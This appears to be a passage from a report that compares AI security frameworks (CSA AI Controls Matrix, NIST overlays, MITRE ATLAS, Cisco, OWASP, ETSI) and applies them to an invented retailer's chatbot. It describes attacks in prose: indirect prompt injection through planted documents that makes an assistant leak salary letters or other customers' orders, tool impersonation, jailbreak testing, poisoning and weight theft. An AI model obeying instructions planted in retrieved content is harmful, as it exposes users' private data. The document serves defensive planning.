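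The Alliance designed the matrix for assessment as well as planning. A company identifies its AI systems, selects the controls that apply to its roles, puts them in place, and then answers a questionnaire (320 questions in version 1.1). It can publish its answers in the Alliance's registry, or pay an outside auditor for a higher level of certification. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* treats this assessment process as at least as important as the rise from 243 control objectives to 247. That is a fair reading, because four extra objectives change little, while customers can compare suppliers' answers to a standard questionnaire.

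### NIST's control overlays

NIST is adapting SP 800-53 to AI by writing overlays, not by adding a separate family of AI controls. An overlay selects controls from the general catalogue and adjusts them for one kind of system. NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview* says that an overlay can start from one of NIST's baselines, which are standard selections of controls, or be independent of them.

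In January 2026 NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, which uses past data to forecast outcomes or classify cases. The outline covers two uses, predicting when equipment will need maintenance and screening job applicants' CVs. NIST's method has three steps:

1. Map attacks to controls. NIST goes through the attacks and mitigations in NIST AI 100-2, its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and finds the SP 800-53 controls that address them.
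2. Identify the controls that an organisation should already have. NIST assumes that the organisation has implemented the moderate baseline, the selection for systems whose failure would cause serious but not catastrophic harm.
3. Tailor the controls to the use. NIST can change a control's wording, suggest values for the settings that organisations choose themselves, or add an explanation of what the control means for AI.

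NIST keeps some of the controls that it identifies in the second step, because AI can change how an organisation should apply a control it already has. Five of the 11 controls that NIST works through as examples are in the moderate baseline. One of them, CM-02, requires an approved record of how a system is set up. A company may already keep such records for its servers, but NIST adds that they should also cover machine learning libraries, model configurations and data pipelines.

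The adjustments are modest so far. NIST adds explanation to all 11 controls but doesn't reword any of the requirements. It suggests a setting only for vulnerability scanning, which should run at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that reflect the risk. NIST lists another 48 controls and enhancements that it may include, and has asked for suggestions of controls that SP 800-53 lacks. Even this selection is broad, covering both automatic voltage controls for power equipment and techniques for protecting personal data.

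AC-06, Least Privilege, shows what an entry looks like:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| General requirement | Give people, and programs acting for them, only the access that their tasks require |
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Life-cycle phase | Continuous |
| Assumption | The organisation may manage access to the AI system through its company-wide identity system |
| Tailoring | Explanation only: apply the rule to services, models and pipelines as well as people |
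| Related attacks | NISTAML.011 and NISTAML.013, which are forms of model and data poisoning |

The general requirement already covers software, but an AI system has more programs that need access, and their needs differ. In the CV example, the training pipeline needs to read records of past hiring decisions and save a new model. The service that scores applicants needs to read only the finished model and the CV it is scoring. If both used one account, an attacker who took over the scoring service could alter the hiring records and poison the next version of the model. NIST therefore suggests that organisations give separate identities to training pipelines, the services that run models, and monitoring agents. Each account should have access only to particular datasets, model files and computing resources, and NIST expects these permissions to change over the life cycle.

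The attack codes show an engineer why a control was included, but they don't record everything the control does. For example, least privilege also makes a model harder to copy, but its entry mentions only poisoning, so anyone using the codes to find defences against theft would miss it.

NIST plans to publish the overlays as a series of reports. IR 8605 will explain the method, and four others will cover predictive AI (8605A), generative AI (8605B), AI developers (8605C) and agents (8605D). Organisations will not have to use the overlays, which NIST offers as a starting point.

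The series is late. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in the US government's 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, and then moved the target to between April and June 2026. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's page, still listed no public draft when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026, and its newest document was the January outline. The update renamed the project, previously called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, after an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Documents from before the order keep their old titles.

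The list of attacks is changing too. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft report that has the same title as NIST AI 100-2 and includes a new index of attacks on agents. NIST is taking comments until 18 December. It mapped the January outline from the 2025 edition, so it may have to repeat part of the first step before it finishes the series.

### The Cyber AI Profile

The overlays specify which controls an organisation should put in place. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework works at a higher level and describes the outcomes an organisation should achieve, such as knowing which services it depends on. It groups 106 detailed outcomes, called subcategories, under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, December 2025) describes what AI changes about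 each of the 106.

They did so for three focus areas. Secure means protecting an organisation's own AI systems, Defend means using AI for security work, and Thwart means resisting attackers who use AI. Each outcome has a proposed priority in each area. A 1 means high priority, 2 means moderate and 3 means "foundational", which Megas and colleagues say is not the same as low. The ratings for one outcome can differ a great deal:

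| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's mission informs how it manages cybersecurity risk | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The organisation understands and manages its legal and contractual duties | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| The organisation understands which outside services it depends on | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The organisation decides how much risk it will accept and keeps that decision up to date | 2 | 2 | 1 |

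Megas and colleagues give accepted risk the highest priority under Thwart because attacks that use AI may call for new limits. Their rating of 1 for legal duties under Defend is harder to interpret. They describe how AI could speed up compliance work but also warn that defensive AI tools handle sensitive logs, so the rating could reflect either the opportunity or the need for care.

Megas and colleagues acknowledge that setting the priorities was subjective, and many readers found the results unclear. NIST analysed more than 1,400 comments on the draft, and its *Discussion Essay* (2026) proposed in April to remove the priorities. Hospitals, shops and power companies use AI in different ways, so one set of ratings is unlikely to suit them all. The ratings could also conflict with those in other profiles that an organisation follows. NIST also worried that managers would find it harder to get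 funding for essential work that the Profile had rated 3.

NIST has not yet resolved this in a new draft. In November 2026, the project's page, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and offered only the December 2025 draft. At a workshop in January, NIST had heard concerns about the Profile's stability, which is another reason for organisations to be careful about basing plans on its details.

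The six functions differ slightly from security disciplines. Detect and Recover name results that several teams may have to work together to achieve. For example, the framework puts making and testing backups under Protect, and restoring systems from them under Recover. The AI Controls Matrix puts both jobs under business continuity, as many organisations do. ISO/IEC 27002 treats every function except Govern as a value of one attribute, and the disciplines as values of another. This is clearer than using one set of categories for both purposes, since managers can use the functions to check that they haven't neglected a stage of security and the disciplines to see who should do the work.

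### Building on existing security work

Reusing a general catalogue saves an organisation from setting up a separate security programme for AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* makes this argument for the overlays, noting that many organisations already apply SP 800-53 and have processes for planning and assessing its controls. A company can give a control on model access to its identity team, add it to the next audit and pay for it from an existing budget. People who attended NIST's meetings on the Profile felt strongly that it should build on existing practice. This shows that practitioners want this approach, but there is little direct evidence that it makes AI systems more secure.

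Arranging controls by discipline also brings in work that AI specialists might forget. Continuity and logging are each a full domain in the AI Controls Matrix, and there are already staff who know how to do this work. If somebody corrupts the index of a company's chatbot, a continuity manager will ask where the backup is and how long staff can work without the chatbot.

Existing methods may still need to change. None of the 59 controls and enhancements in NIST's outline comes from the incident response or contingency planning families. The list is incomplete, and organisations with the moderate baseline will have basic measures of both kinds, but those measures may not suit AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a NIST workshop on AI incident response with more than 400 participants. In its workshop report, NIST warned that conventional incident response "may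 fracture or be incomplete" for AI. It plans to revise its main guide to incident response and to examine how logging should change. With the chatbot, for example, an attacker might have planted a false document months ago. The backups would probably contain it too, and a team that followed its usual recovery plan would restore it along with the index.

Commenters on the Profile raised a related concern about the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the Profile uses wherever it finds nothing special about AI. NIST defends the idea by pointing out, correctly, that encrypting a stored model is no different from encrypting other stored data. Some commenters replied that models also face extraction and prompt attacks, which require more than standard controls. Encryption doesn't stop somebody from copying a model by collecting its answers, so a company that protects a model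 file in the usual way may still need new measures for the model in use.

NIST now prefers to write that it identified "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations". This avoids the question of what counts as standard, which varies between industries. Under NIST's preferred definition, though, the phrase would still mean that an organisation's existing programme is sufficient for AI systems, within its acceptable risk. Whether that is true depends on how good the programme is. NIST has doubts about assuming too much, and in the overlay outline it asks for other ways to decide which controls an organisation already has. A small company without a security programme would need general guidance before using the overlays, as it would with OWASP's guide.

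Companies that do have such a programme still need to work out what AI adds to it, and the general entries in the Profile can help. In a summary on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, a law firm picks out several, including inventories that cover models, agents, datasets and access keys, and checks on where training data came from. Most security teams already keep inventories and check suppliers, so these entries extend that work to things the teams may not have tracked before.

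### Where AI-specific attacks end up

Critics can object that this arrangement scatters the defences against a single AI attack across many headings, so nobody sees the attack as a whole. They can also make the opposite objection, that it confines AI to one heading, so most security staff can ignore it.

The AI Controls Matrix places AI-specific controls in several domains, not only in Model Security. Bregkou counts seven such controls that the matrix has and AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, lacks. The five that Bregkou names belong to five different domains. Secure serialisation is in Model Security, protection against prompt injection is in Application and Interface Security, and a check on the relevance of training data is in the data domain. Tests of the response to AI incidents come under incident management, and a list of a service's components comes under supply chain management.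 A company will still miss four of these five controls if its managers hand Model Security to the data scientists and assume that the earlier cloud audit covered the other 17 domains.

The objection that these frameworks scatter the defences against a single threat is largely correct. Bregkou also lists prompt injection among the threats that Model Security addresses, so a reader who wants all the defences against it has to look in at least two domains. NIST's outline has the same problem, since its examples link forms of model poisoning to controls in the access control, configuration management, risk assessment and system integrity families.

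Some scattering of controls is unavoidable, because defending against one attack often requires several kinds of work. To prevent model poisoning, one person has to restrict access to the training data, another has to check the supplier's files, and a third has to watch for strange behaviour. Google's map also splits its controls for data poisoning between two of its four areas. A discipline-based framework at least puts each task where the person who does it will look.

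Facets can bring the tasks for an attack back together if there is a label for that attack. The Alliance's nine threat categories include data poisoning and model theft, so a reader can filter the matrix for either, but there is no category for prompt injection. Someone protecting a company chatbot from instructions hidden in a document would have to filter for model manipulation, insecure apps or plugins, and perhaps sensitive data disclosure, then decide which results are relevant.

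## How do frameworks arranged by attack or by life-cycle stage work?

In a framework arranged by attack, readers can look up prompt injection or model theft directly instead of gathering the material from several disciplines. A framework arranged by life-cycle stage lists the duties of the people who build and run the system, roughly in the order the work comes up.

### Attacks as a sequence of steps

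MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general. According to CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS*, MITRE began the work in 2020 with Microsoft and other contributors from industry and universities, and relaunched it under its present name in 2021.

ATLAS has two main levels. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one step, and a technique is a way of achieving that aim. Some techniques have sub-techniques, which describe variations.

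Suppose an outsider wants the salary letters in the company chatbot's index. The attacker might first ask harmless questions to learn which documents the chatbot can search, an aim called reconnaissance. The attacker then gets a document with hidden instructions into the index. Those instructions make the chatbot put the text of a letter in a web link that leads to the attacker's server. The aim of this step is exfiltration, or getting data out. Seeing the attack as a sequence helps the defenders because they don't have to block every step. If the application blocks links to outside servers, the letter stays inside the company even though the first two steps succeeded.

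The evidence for ATLAS comes largely from case studies. MITRE breaks each case into steps, links the steps to techniques, and shows the examples on each technique's page. CyberDefenders reports that published research or a documented incident supports every technique in the catalogue. Research and incidents are different kinds of support, because an attack that works in a laboratory may be too slow or expensive for criminals to use.

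MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a "technique maturity" label, which shows how much evidence there is that a technique works. A technique labelled "feasible", for example, has worked in a research or academic setting. Cunningham (2026), writing for MITRE, announced a filter based on the label, so a company with little time can begin with the better-established attacks.

ATLAS has grown quickly:

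| Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| February 2026 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| By August 2026 | 16 | 170, probably including sub-techniques | | 57 |

The first two rows come from MITRE's release notes, including *October 2021* (2021). The February figures are from *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an independent guide, and the latest are from EC-Council, which certifies security professionals. Techniques and sub-techniques together already totalled 140 in February, so the last row shows an increase of about a fifth in six months, not a doubling.

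ATLAS has grown partly because MITRE has put more work into it. The Secure AI project, run by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (MITRE CTID), worked on more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and covered more attacks on agents. The project team also moved ATLAS to monthly releases and helped produce the first of its rapid reports on new incidents. The longer catalogue is therefore weak evidence that attacks on AI have become more common.

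Defenders who use ATLAS also need the older ATT&CK catalogue, which covers ordinary methods such as stealing an administrator's password to reach a model's server. The division between the two catalogues is changing. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that the October release of ATT&CK added techniques that target or use AI.

### What an attacker wants, controls and knows

NIST AI 100-2, the catalogue that NIST is using to choose controls for its overlays, focuses more on what an attacker needs for an attack to work than on the sequence of the attack. The 2025 edition first separates predictive AI from generative AI. It then classifies attacks by the stage of learning in which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

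The stage is either training or deployment. NIST recognises three attacker goals for both kinds of AI: making the system unavailable, undermining the integrity of its output, and compromising privacy. For generative AI it adds misuse, which means getting the model to produce material that its developers tried to prevent. Capabilities describe what the attacker can control, such as the training data, the model itself, or only the questions sent to it. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about the model, to "black-box", where the attacker can only send inputs and see the results.

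Two attacks on a system that screens job applicants show how these labels work together:

| Label | Somebody falsifies past hiring records | An applicant alters a CV to fool the model |
|---|---|---|
| System | Predictive AI | Predictive AI |
| Stage | Training | Deployment |
| Goal | Integrity: the model favours a certain kind of applicant | Integrity: the model misjudges one applicant |
| Capability | Changing some of the training data | Changing one input |
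| Knowledge | Possibly little about the model | Possibly none, though more knowledge makes it easier |

The attacker's goal is much the same in both cases, but the capabilities needed are very different. Any applicant can alter a CV, while only someone with access to the records, or to a source that feeds them, can falsify the hiring history. A company can use this difference to judge which attacks are realistic for its own system. The knowledge label also helps in interpreting test results. If testers broke the model after its developers gave them the weights, the result does not show that an outsider could do the same, although the test may be a sensible precaution in case the weights leak.

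NIST repeats some methods because it sorts them by goal. Model poisoning appears under both availability and integrity, because an attacker can tamper with a model either to make it useless or to change particular answers. Indirect prompt injection can serve availability, integrity or privacy goals. The repeats are reasonable because the damage differs in each case, but they inflate the total, as Databricks' repeats do.

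The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* notes that NIST says it does not intend the terms and definitions in its catalogue to be exhaustive. A tester who has tried every attack in the catalogue has therefore covered only the known types that NIST chose to describe, and the revision now out for comment will add more.

### From attacker objectives to tests

Like ATLAS, Cisco's framework has one level for why attackers act and another for how. It places procedures, the exact tools and steps attackers use, below its objectives, techniques and subtechniques. Cisco gives examples of procedures but doesn't try to count them because they change too fast.

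The numbering follows the hierarchy. Objective 1 is goal hijacking, or diverting the system from its intended purpose, and technique 1.1 is direct prompt injection. Technique 3.1, impersonation, divides into hiding an identity (3.1.1) and posing as a trusted agent or service (3.1.2). In Cisco's example of 3.1.2, an attacker registers a malicious tool under the same name as a company's database tool but with higher priority. Agents that call the database then send their queries to the attacker.

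This scheme lists each technique under one objective, although Cisco acknowledges that many serve several. Injecting prompts into a group of cooperating agents is listed under goal hijacking, but it can also help an attacker steal data or gain extra permissions. Cisco lists detection evasion under supply chain compromise, while saying that it can support nearly every other objective. A tester who looked only under data theft could easily overlook detection evasion.

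The top level also mixes methods with aims. Impersonation is both an objective and the technique beneath it, though few attackers want to impersonate somebody for its own sake. Supply chain compromise is likewise a way to do something else, such as steal data or run malicious code.

Cisco adds a second list, which has 25 kinds of harmful content in five groups. Sixteen are in the group for safety and toxicity, which includes hate speech, self-harm and scams. The other groups cover cyberattacks, false or unauthorised advice, intellectual property and privacy. This list is arranged by outcome, and the harms can occur without an attacker, as when a chatbot gives bad medical advice to somebody who asked an honest question.

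Both lists apply when an attacker manipulates a model into producing harmful content. Cisco recommends testing combinations, such as whether various jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions) can produce each type of content. Five jailbreak methods and 25 content categories would give 125 tests. The results might show that one method produces malware but not hate speech, a difference that a single score for "jailbreak resistance" would hide. Because the number of tests rises quickly, Cisco tells organisations to choose objectives according to their industry, their system and the level of risk they accept.

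The framework is less developed as a guide to defence. Cisco says organisations can map each objective to controls that prevent, detect or correct an attack, but the framework's first release doesn't include all of those mappings. A security team can use the framework to find out that the chatbot leaks letters, but needs another source to decide which permissions to change.

### A short list with mixed headings

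The best-known list in the field doesn't keep to attacks. *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from the OWASP GenAI Security Project, ranks the ten risks that the project considers most critical for applications built on large language models. Its headings name several different kinds of thing:

| Rank | Entry | What the heading mainly names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | An attack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | An outcome |
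| 3 | Excessive agency | A design fault |
| 4 | Supply chain | A place where problems enter |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | An attack |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | A design fault |
| 7 | Misinformation | An outcome |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | An outcome |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | A component |
| 10 | Improper output handling | A design fault |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives definitions that support most of these labels. Prompt injection is a route to other harms, including disclosure. Disclosure happens when confidential data gets out through an unauthorised channel, whatever the cause. Excessive agency comes from giving a model too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy, and exists before anything goes wrong. The label "attack" is slightly too narrow for prompt injection, because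 OWASP includes input from a legitimate user that accidentally changes the model's behaviour.

The ninth entry covers the searchable index and the embeddings in it. An SC Media article produced with OWASP describes how one customer of a shared system might infer what is in another's documents even when the login controls work. An engineer can tell from the heading where to look, but the faults there can range from poisoned search results to missing permissions.

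These headings overlap. For example, a planted document might contain instructions for the company chatbot to find a salary letter and email it to an outsider. The document is a prompt injection, and the leak is a disclosure. If the chatbot had no need to send email, the incident also involves excessive agency. If the index ignored the letter's access permissions, the ninth entry applies too. One incident can therefore fit four of the ten headings, each describing part of it.

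This affects incident counts. If injection caused 100 leaks, an analyst who files them by cause will record 100 injections, while one who files them by outcome will record 100 disclosures. An analyst who files each leak under both will have 200 records for 100 incidents.

OWASP had to classify incidents to rank its 2026 list. Earlier editions relied on a vote by practitioners. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, classified the 6,639 that had enough detail, and gave them a quarter of the weight in the ranking, with the vote making up the rest.

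Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incident numbers alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to defend against it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the risk were low, and the incident data can't be used to tell which is true. The mixed headings may also have contributed. People who report an incident often know what leaked before they know how, so some injections could be recorded as disclosures. Misinformation, another outcome, also ranked much higher in the incident data than in the vote. But excessive agency is a design fault, not an outcome, and the data supported its rise from sixth place to third, so the headings can explain only part of the difference.

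OWASP limits the overlap by drawing boundaries between neighbouring entries. Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools, summarises several of these boundaries. Wrong output counts as misinformation, while unsafe use of output, such as running it as code without checking it, counts as improper output handling. Weaknesses in embeddings are separate from prompt injection because an attacker can exploit them with text that contains no instructions. Some entries still overlap. For example, a password leaked from the hidden instructions that an application gives its model counts as hidden context exposure, but it is also sensitive information.

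The boundaries between categories can also leave gaps. OWASP once had a separate entry for model theft and later merged it into unbounded consumption. That entry suits copying a model by collecting its answers, but stealing the weights from a server does not involve using the model, so that kind of theft no longer has an obvious heading.

Even so, the mixture suits the list's purpose. Respan notes that OWASP presents such documents as awareness and guidance, not as requirements. A reader with little time needs to learn which problems are serious and what to do about them, and the most useful kind of name varies by problem. The name "excessive agency" suggests the remedy, which is to remove tools and permissions. Naming the problem after an attack would hide the fact that excessive agency also lets the model's own mistakes cause damage. Because the list has only ten entries, OWASP also had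 reason to avoid narrow categories. For example, it put instructions hidden in images and audio under prompt injection instead of giving them their own entry.

The same choices cause more trouble when people use the list as a baseline, as Respan says auditors and large buyers already do with OWASP's material. If a supplier reports one finding in one category and none in the other nine, that finding could be a single fault or a chain of four, depending on how the tester filed it. The codes also change meaning between editions. LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026, so readers can misinterpret an old test report if they don't check its date.

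The 2026 list is also narrower than its title might suggest. OWASP now treats the model as one component of an application and has a separate list for agents.

### Duties in order of work

techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces ETSI's standard EN 304 223 to guidelines from British and American cyber agencies and to a British government code of practice. ETSI adopted it as a European Standard in December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

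The 13 principles contain 72 numbered provisions:

| Phase | Principles | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Raise awareness of threats; design for security; evaluate threats and manage risks; enable human responsibility | 26 |
| Secure development | Protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test and evaluate | 31 |
| Secure deployment | Communicate with users and others affected | 5 |
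| Secure maintenance | Provide updates and patches; monitor behaviour | 8 |
| Secure end of life | Dispose of data and models properly | 2 |

ETSI (2025) called the 72 items "trackable" when it announced an earlier version. Provisions usually name who must act. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control the permissions and integrity of its data. The company with the chatbot has all three roles because it built the application, runs it and owns the documents. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

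The principle on documentation shows how ETSI turns a general aim into something that an assessor can check:

| Level | What it asks for | What an assessor could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Principle 8 | Document data, models and prompts | Too general to check alone |
| Provision 5.2.4-2 ("shall") | Record how developers obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it | A record for each public source |
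| Provision 5.2.4-2.1 ("should") | Include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection | Completed entries in those records |

Suppose researchers discover that somebody altered a popular website in March. Developers who recorded when they collected each page can check whether their copy predates the change. Without the date, they might have to assume that the whole dataset is suspect.

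Other provisions are harder to assess. One requires developers and operators to make systems that withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. An assessor has to decide which attacks to try and how much resistance is enough before confirming that a system complies. ETSI accepts that some risk will remain after an organisation has applied controls, and has a separate specification, TS 104 216, on how to assess conformity.

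An ordered list shows a project manager what the team must finish before launch. In ETSI's standard, 57 of the 72 provisions come under design or development, the stages before launch. But the order is not strict. Disaster recovery plans and asset protection are listed under development, though the operator will need them for as long as the system runs. Testing before launch is also listed under development, and ETSI added a note under deployment to remind readers of it.

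A team returns to earlier phases after an update. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version of the model and testing its security again. This matters for a company that rents its model, because the supplier may replace the model while the chatbot is in daily use. A manager who expects a project to go through each phase only once would miss the new tests.

### Uses and gaps

Attack catalogues are good sources for test plans. A tester can choose techniques that apply to the system, try them, and record which ones worked. The catalogues also give people common names for what they find. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, says that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise, and it suggests ATLAS for threat modelling. Thoughtworks is reporting from practice and does not compare teams that used the catalogue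 with teams that did not. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* points out that MITRE publishes the ATLAS data in a standard format, so monitoring software can label an alert with the same technique code that a tester used in a report.

Accidents fit poorly into these catalogues. In the accidental salary leak, for example, nobody uses a tactic, so a tester who tried only hostile techniques might never ask the ordinary question that exposes the fault. OWASP's list covers accidents better because disclosure and excessive agency do not depend on an attacker's intention.

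ATLAS also covers little routine organisational work, because MITRE chooses its mitigations to counter particular attack techniques. Organisations need to arrange cover for a security manager's holiday and collect departing employees' laptops, but neither task counters a particular technique for attacking AI. ETSI includes more of this work, with provisions on staff training, incident plans and contracts.

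A catalogue that requires evidence will also lag behind new attacks. MITRE reduces the delay by accepting research demonstrations and publishing monthly, but it cannot list methods that attackers keep secret. Case studies depend on someone detecting an attack and being willing to describe it, so an organisation that tests only against the catalogue prepares only for attacks that others have already found.

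ETSI's duties do not depend so closely on known attacks. Restricting the chatbot's permissions to what it needs will limit the damage from both new and old attack methods. But the duties lack detail about how attacks work. ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction but not in any of the 72 provisions. An engineer who reads that developers must check and clean inputs doesn't learn that a retrieved document can contain instructions.

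ETSI relies on the attack catalogues for threat analysis. Its third principle requires developers and operators to analyse threats, and the references for that principle include ATLAS and the 2023 edition of NIST AI 100-2. NIST has since published a newer edition, which engineers who follow the reference will need to find themselves.

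## What does the same system look like in each kind of framework, and who is helped by which?

Consider a retailer whose customers put questions to a support assistant. The assistant runs on a language model that the retailer rents from a supplier, and it searches an index of help articles and order records before it answers. Sellers who trade on the retailer's site write some of the articles. The retailer has also trained a classifier, a smaller model that flags suspicious refund requests, and keeps its weights in the company's own cloud account. Three things happen:

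- A planted help article contains hidden instructions, and the assistant shows one customer another customer's order.
- A former contractor logs in through an account that nobody closed and copies the classifier's weights.
- The hosted model is unavailable for a day.

The retailer is invented, and another reader could classify some of these events differently. The example illustrates how the frameworks work and is not evidence of how organisations behave.

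### Three events in four frameworks

In the table, Google's SAIF map is the example of a framework arranged by component, and OWASP's 2026 top ten for language model applications is the example of one arranged by attack. The AI Controls Matrix and the more general SP 800-53 are both examples of arrangement by discipline. The matrix codes are from version 1.1, as listed in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*.

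| Event | Framework | Entries and main controls | Missing or split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted article | SAIF map | Prompt Injection and Sensitive Data Disclosure; input and output validation, adversarial training and testing, agent permissions | Two entries; no link to the ordinary control on user access |
| | AI Controls Matrix | AIS-09 Input Validation; AIS-10 Output Validation; AIS-15 Prompt Differentiation; IAM-15 Authorization Mechanisms; possibly I&S-06 Segmentation and Segregation | Split between two or three domains |
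| | SP 800-53 | AC-03 Access Enforcement; AC-04 Information Flow Enforcement; SI-10 Information Input Validation | No control for separating instructions from data |
| | OWASP top ten | LLM01 Prompt Injection; LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure; LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Three entries for one leak |
| Copied classifier | SAIF map | Model Exfiltration; model and data inventory, access controls, secure-by-default tooling | Nothing specific on closing old accounts |
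| | AI Controls Matrix | HRS-05 Asset Returns; HRS-06 Employment Termination; IAM-07 User Access Changes and Revocation; IAM-10 Management of Privileged Access Roles; IAM-16 Need to Know; LOG-05 Audit Logs Monitoring and Response | Split between three domains |
| | SP 800-53 | PS-04 Personnel Termination; AC-02 Account Management; AC-06 Least Privilege; AU-06 Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting | Split between three families; no mention of model weights |
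| | OWASP top ten | None | The classifier is not a language model, and model theft no longer has its own entry |
| Day's outage | SAIF map | None, unless a flood of queries caused it (Denial of ML Service) | No entry for a supplier's failure |
| | AI Controls Matrix | BCR-02 to BCR-07 and BCR-09, on planning for disruption, practising, communicating and recovering | The main controls are in one domain |
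| | SP 800-53 | CP-02 Contingency Plan; CP-04 Contingency Plan Testing; SA-09 External System Services | Split between two families |
| | OWASP top ten | None | Nobody attacked the application |

The version number matters because the Alliance has reused some codes. In Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, an independent index of the earlier version, IAM-16 is the authorisation control. That control is now IAM-15, and IAM-16 covers need-to-know access. Input validation has moved from AIS-08 to AIS-09. A company that copies old codes into a new audit plan could check the wrong control without noticing.

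### The planted article

The leak depends on two faults. When a customer asks about a late parcel, the search returns the planted article along with the order records that best match the question, no matter whose they are. The model then follows the article's instruction to print every order record in its prompt. If the search returned only the customer's own orders, the hidden instructions could still distort the answer, but they couldn't expose anybody else's purchases.

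On Google's map, the cause is Prompt Injection and the result is Sensitive Data Disclosure. The disclosure entry fits loosely, since Google mostly describes it as a risk to training data, users' conversations and the standing instructions in a prompt. Google names three controls against disclosure in its list of risks but links eight to it in its list of controls, so the advice an engineer gets depends on which list they start with. One of the five extra controls, agent permissions, comes closest to the missing check on the search, because it limits an assistant's access to what the user's query requires.

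The AI Controls Matrix deals with the two faults separately. AIS-15 calls for a way for the model to distinguish a user's instructions from data and from the application's own instructions. IAM-15 calls for a check that people have permission for the data they request. The Cloud Security Alliance gives auditors several pages of steps for AIS-15 but five short steps for IAM-15. Most of the AIS-15 tests concern text that users type, although one covers instructions in data fields, and none of the IAM-15 steps mentions a search index. An auditor who followed the steps literally could try to trick the model through the chat window, confirm that the login system works, and never check whose orders the search returns.

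I&S-06, which separates the customers of a shared service, might also apply. Its audit steps include looking for ways around that separation. But the Alliance wrote it for tenants, meaning organisations or people with their own space on a cloud service, and auditors could disagree about whether shoppers count as tenants.

SP 800-53 predates the term "prompt injection", so it has no control for whether a model can distinguish instructions from data. SI-10 covers whether inputs have the expected format and content, but a well-written help article might pass that check. However, AC-03 would have prevented this leak, because it requires a system to enforce its access rules, and a search that ignores who is asking fails to do that.

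The first entry in OWASP's list would alert a security team to the possibility of a planted article, which neither AC-03 nor IAM-15 would do. But the missing search filter belongs under the ninth entry, so a team that stopped at the first might strengthen the model and leave the search unfiltered.

### The copied classifier

Google's Model Exfiltration entry fits the theft almost exactly. It covers both insiders and outsiders who take over an insider's account, and it notes that a model file is small enough to copy easily. The main control, minimising internal access to models and weights, is sound advice, but it doesn't lead a reader to the actual failure, which is that the contractor's account stayed open after the contractor left.

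The matrix is much more specific about the failure. Under HRS-05, which covers contractors as well as employees, auditors check that the procedure for returning laptops connects to the procedure for removing access. IAM-10 requires time limits on privileged access, so the contractor's rights could have expired even if everybody forgot about them. LOG-05 gives the retailer a last chance to notice an unusual download.

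There is still a small gap between these controls. The audit steps for HRS-06 call for immediately removing a leaver's access to source code, user databases and deployment pipelines, but they don't mention stored models. Model weights appear in the steps for IAM-16. A personnel manager who worked only from HRS-06 could complete every item and still leave the leaver with access to the classifier's weights.

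None of these controls is in the Model Security domain, so a data scientist who read only that domain could miss the account problem. Open Security Architecture links HRS-05, HRS-06 and IAM-07 to a single control in NIST SP 800-53, PS-04, which any personnel department would recognise. (PS-07 also applies if the contractor worked for an outside firm.) But the department wouldn't learn from SP 800-53 that a file of model weights in a storage account may be worth stealing. The retailer has to record the weights in its own inventory before the general controls will protect them.

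OWASP's top ten is the wrong list for this event, although older documents can point readers to it. A table from the research organisation RAND links access controls on weights to "LLM10: Model Theft", but that entry is from an earlier edition, and LLM10 in the 2026 list is improper output handling. RAND also cites an entry on model stealing from a separate OWASP list for machine learning, which suits a classifier better. A tester could use MITRE's ATLAS for the theft of the model and ATT&CK for the misuse of the account.

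### The day without the model

Google defines Denial of ML Service as an attack with queries that use too many resources. The map has no entry for a power failure or a faulty update at the supplier. If a flood of queries caused the outage, Denial of ML Service would fit, but its advice would be of limited use to the retailer. Google assigns the risk to model consumers and recommends controlling who can use the application. The retailer can limit its own customers' queries, but it can't protect the supplier from queries that come from elsewhere.

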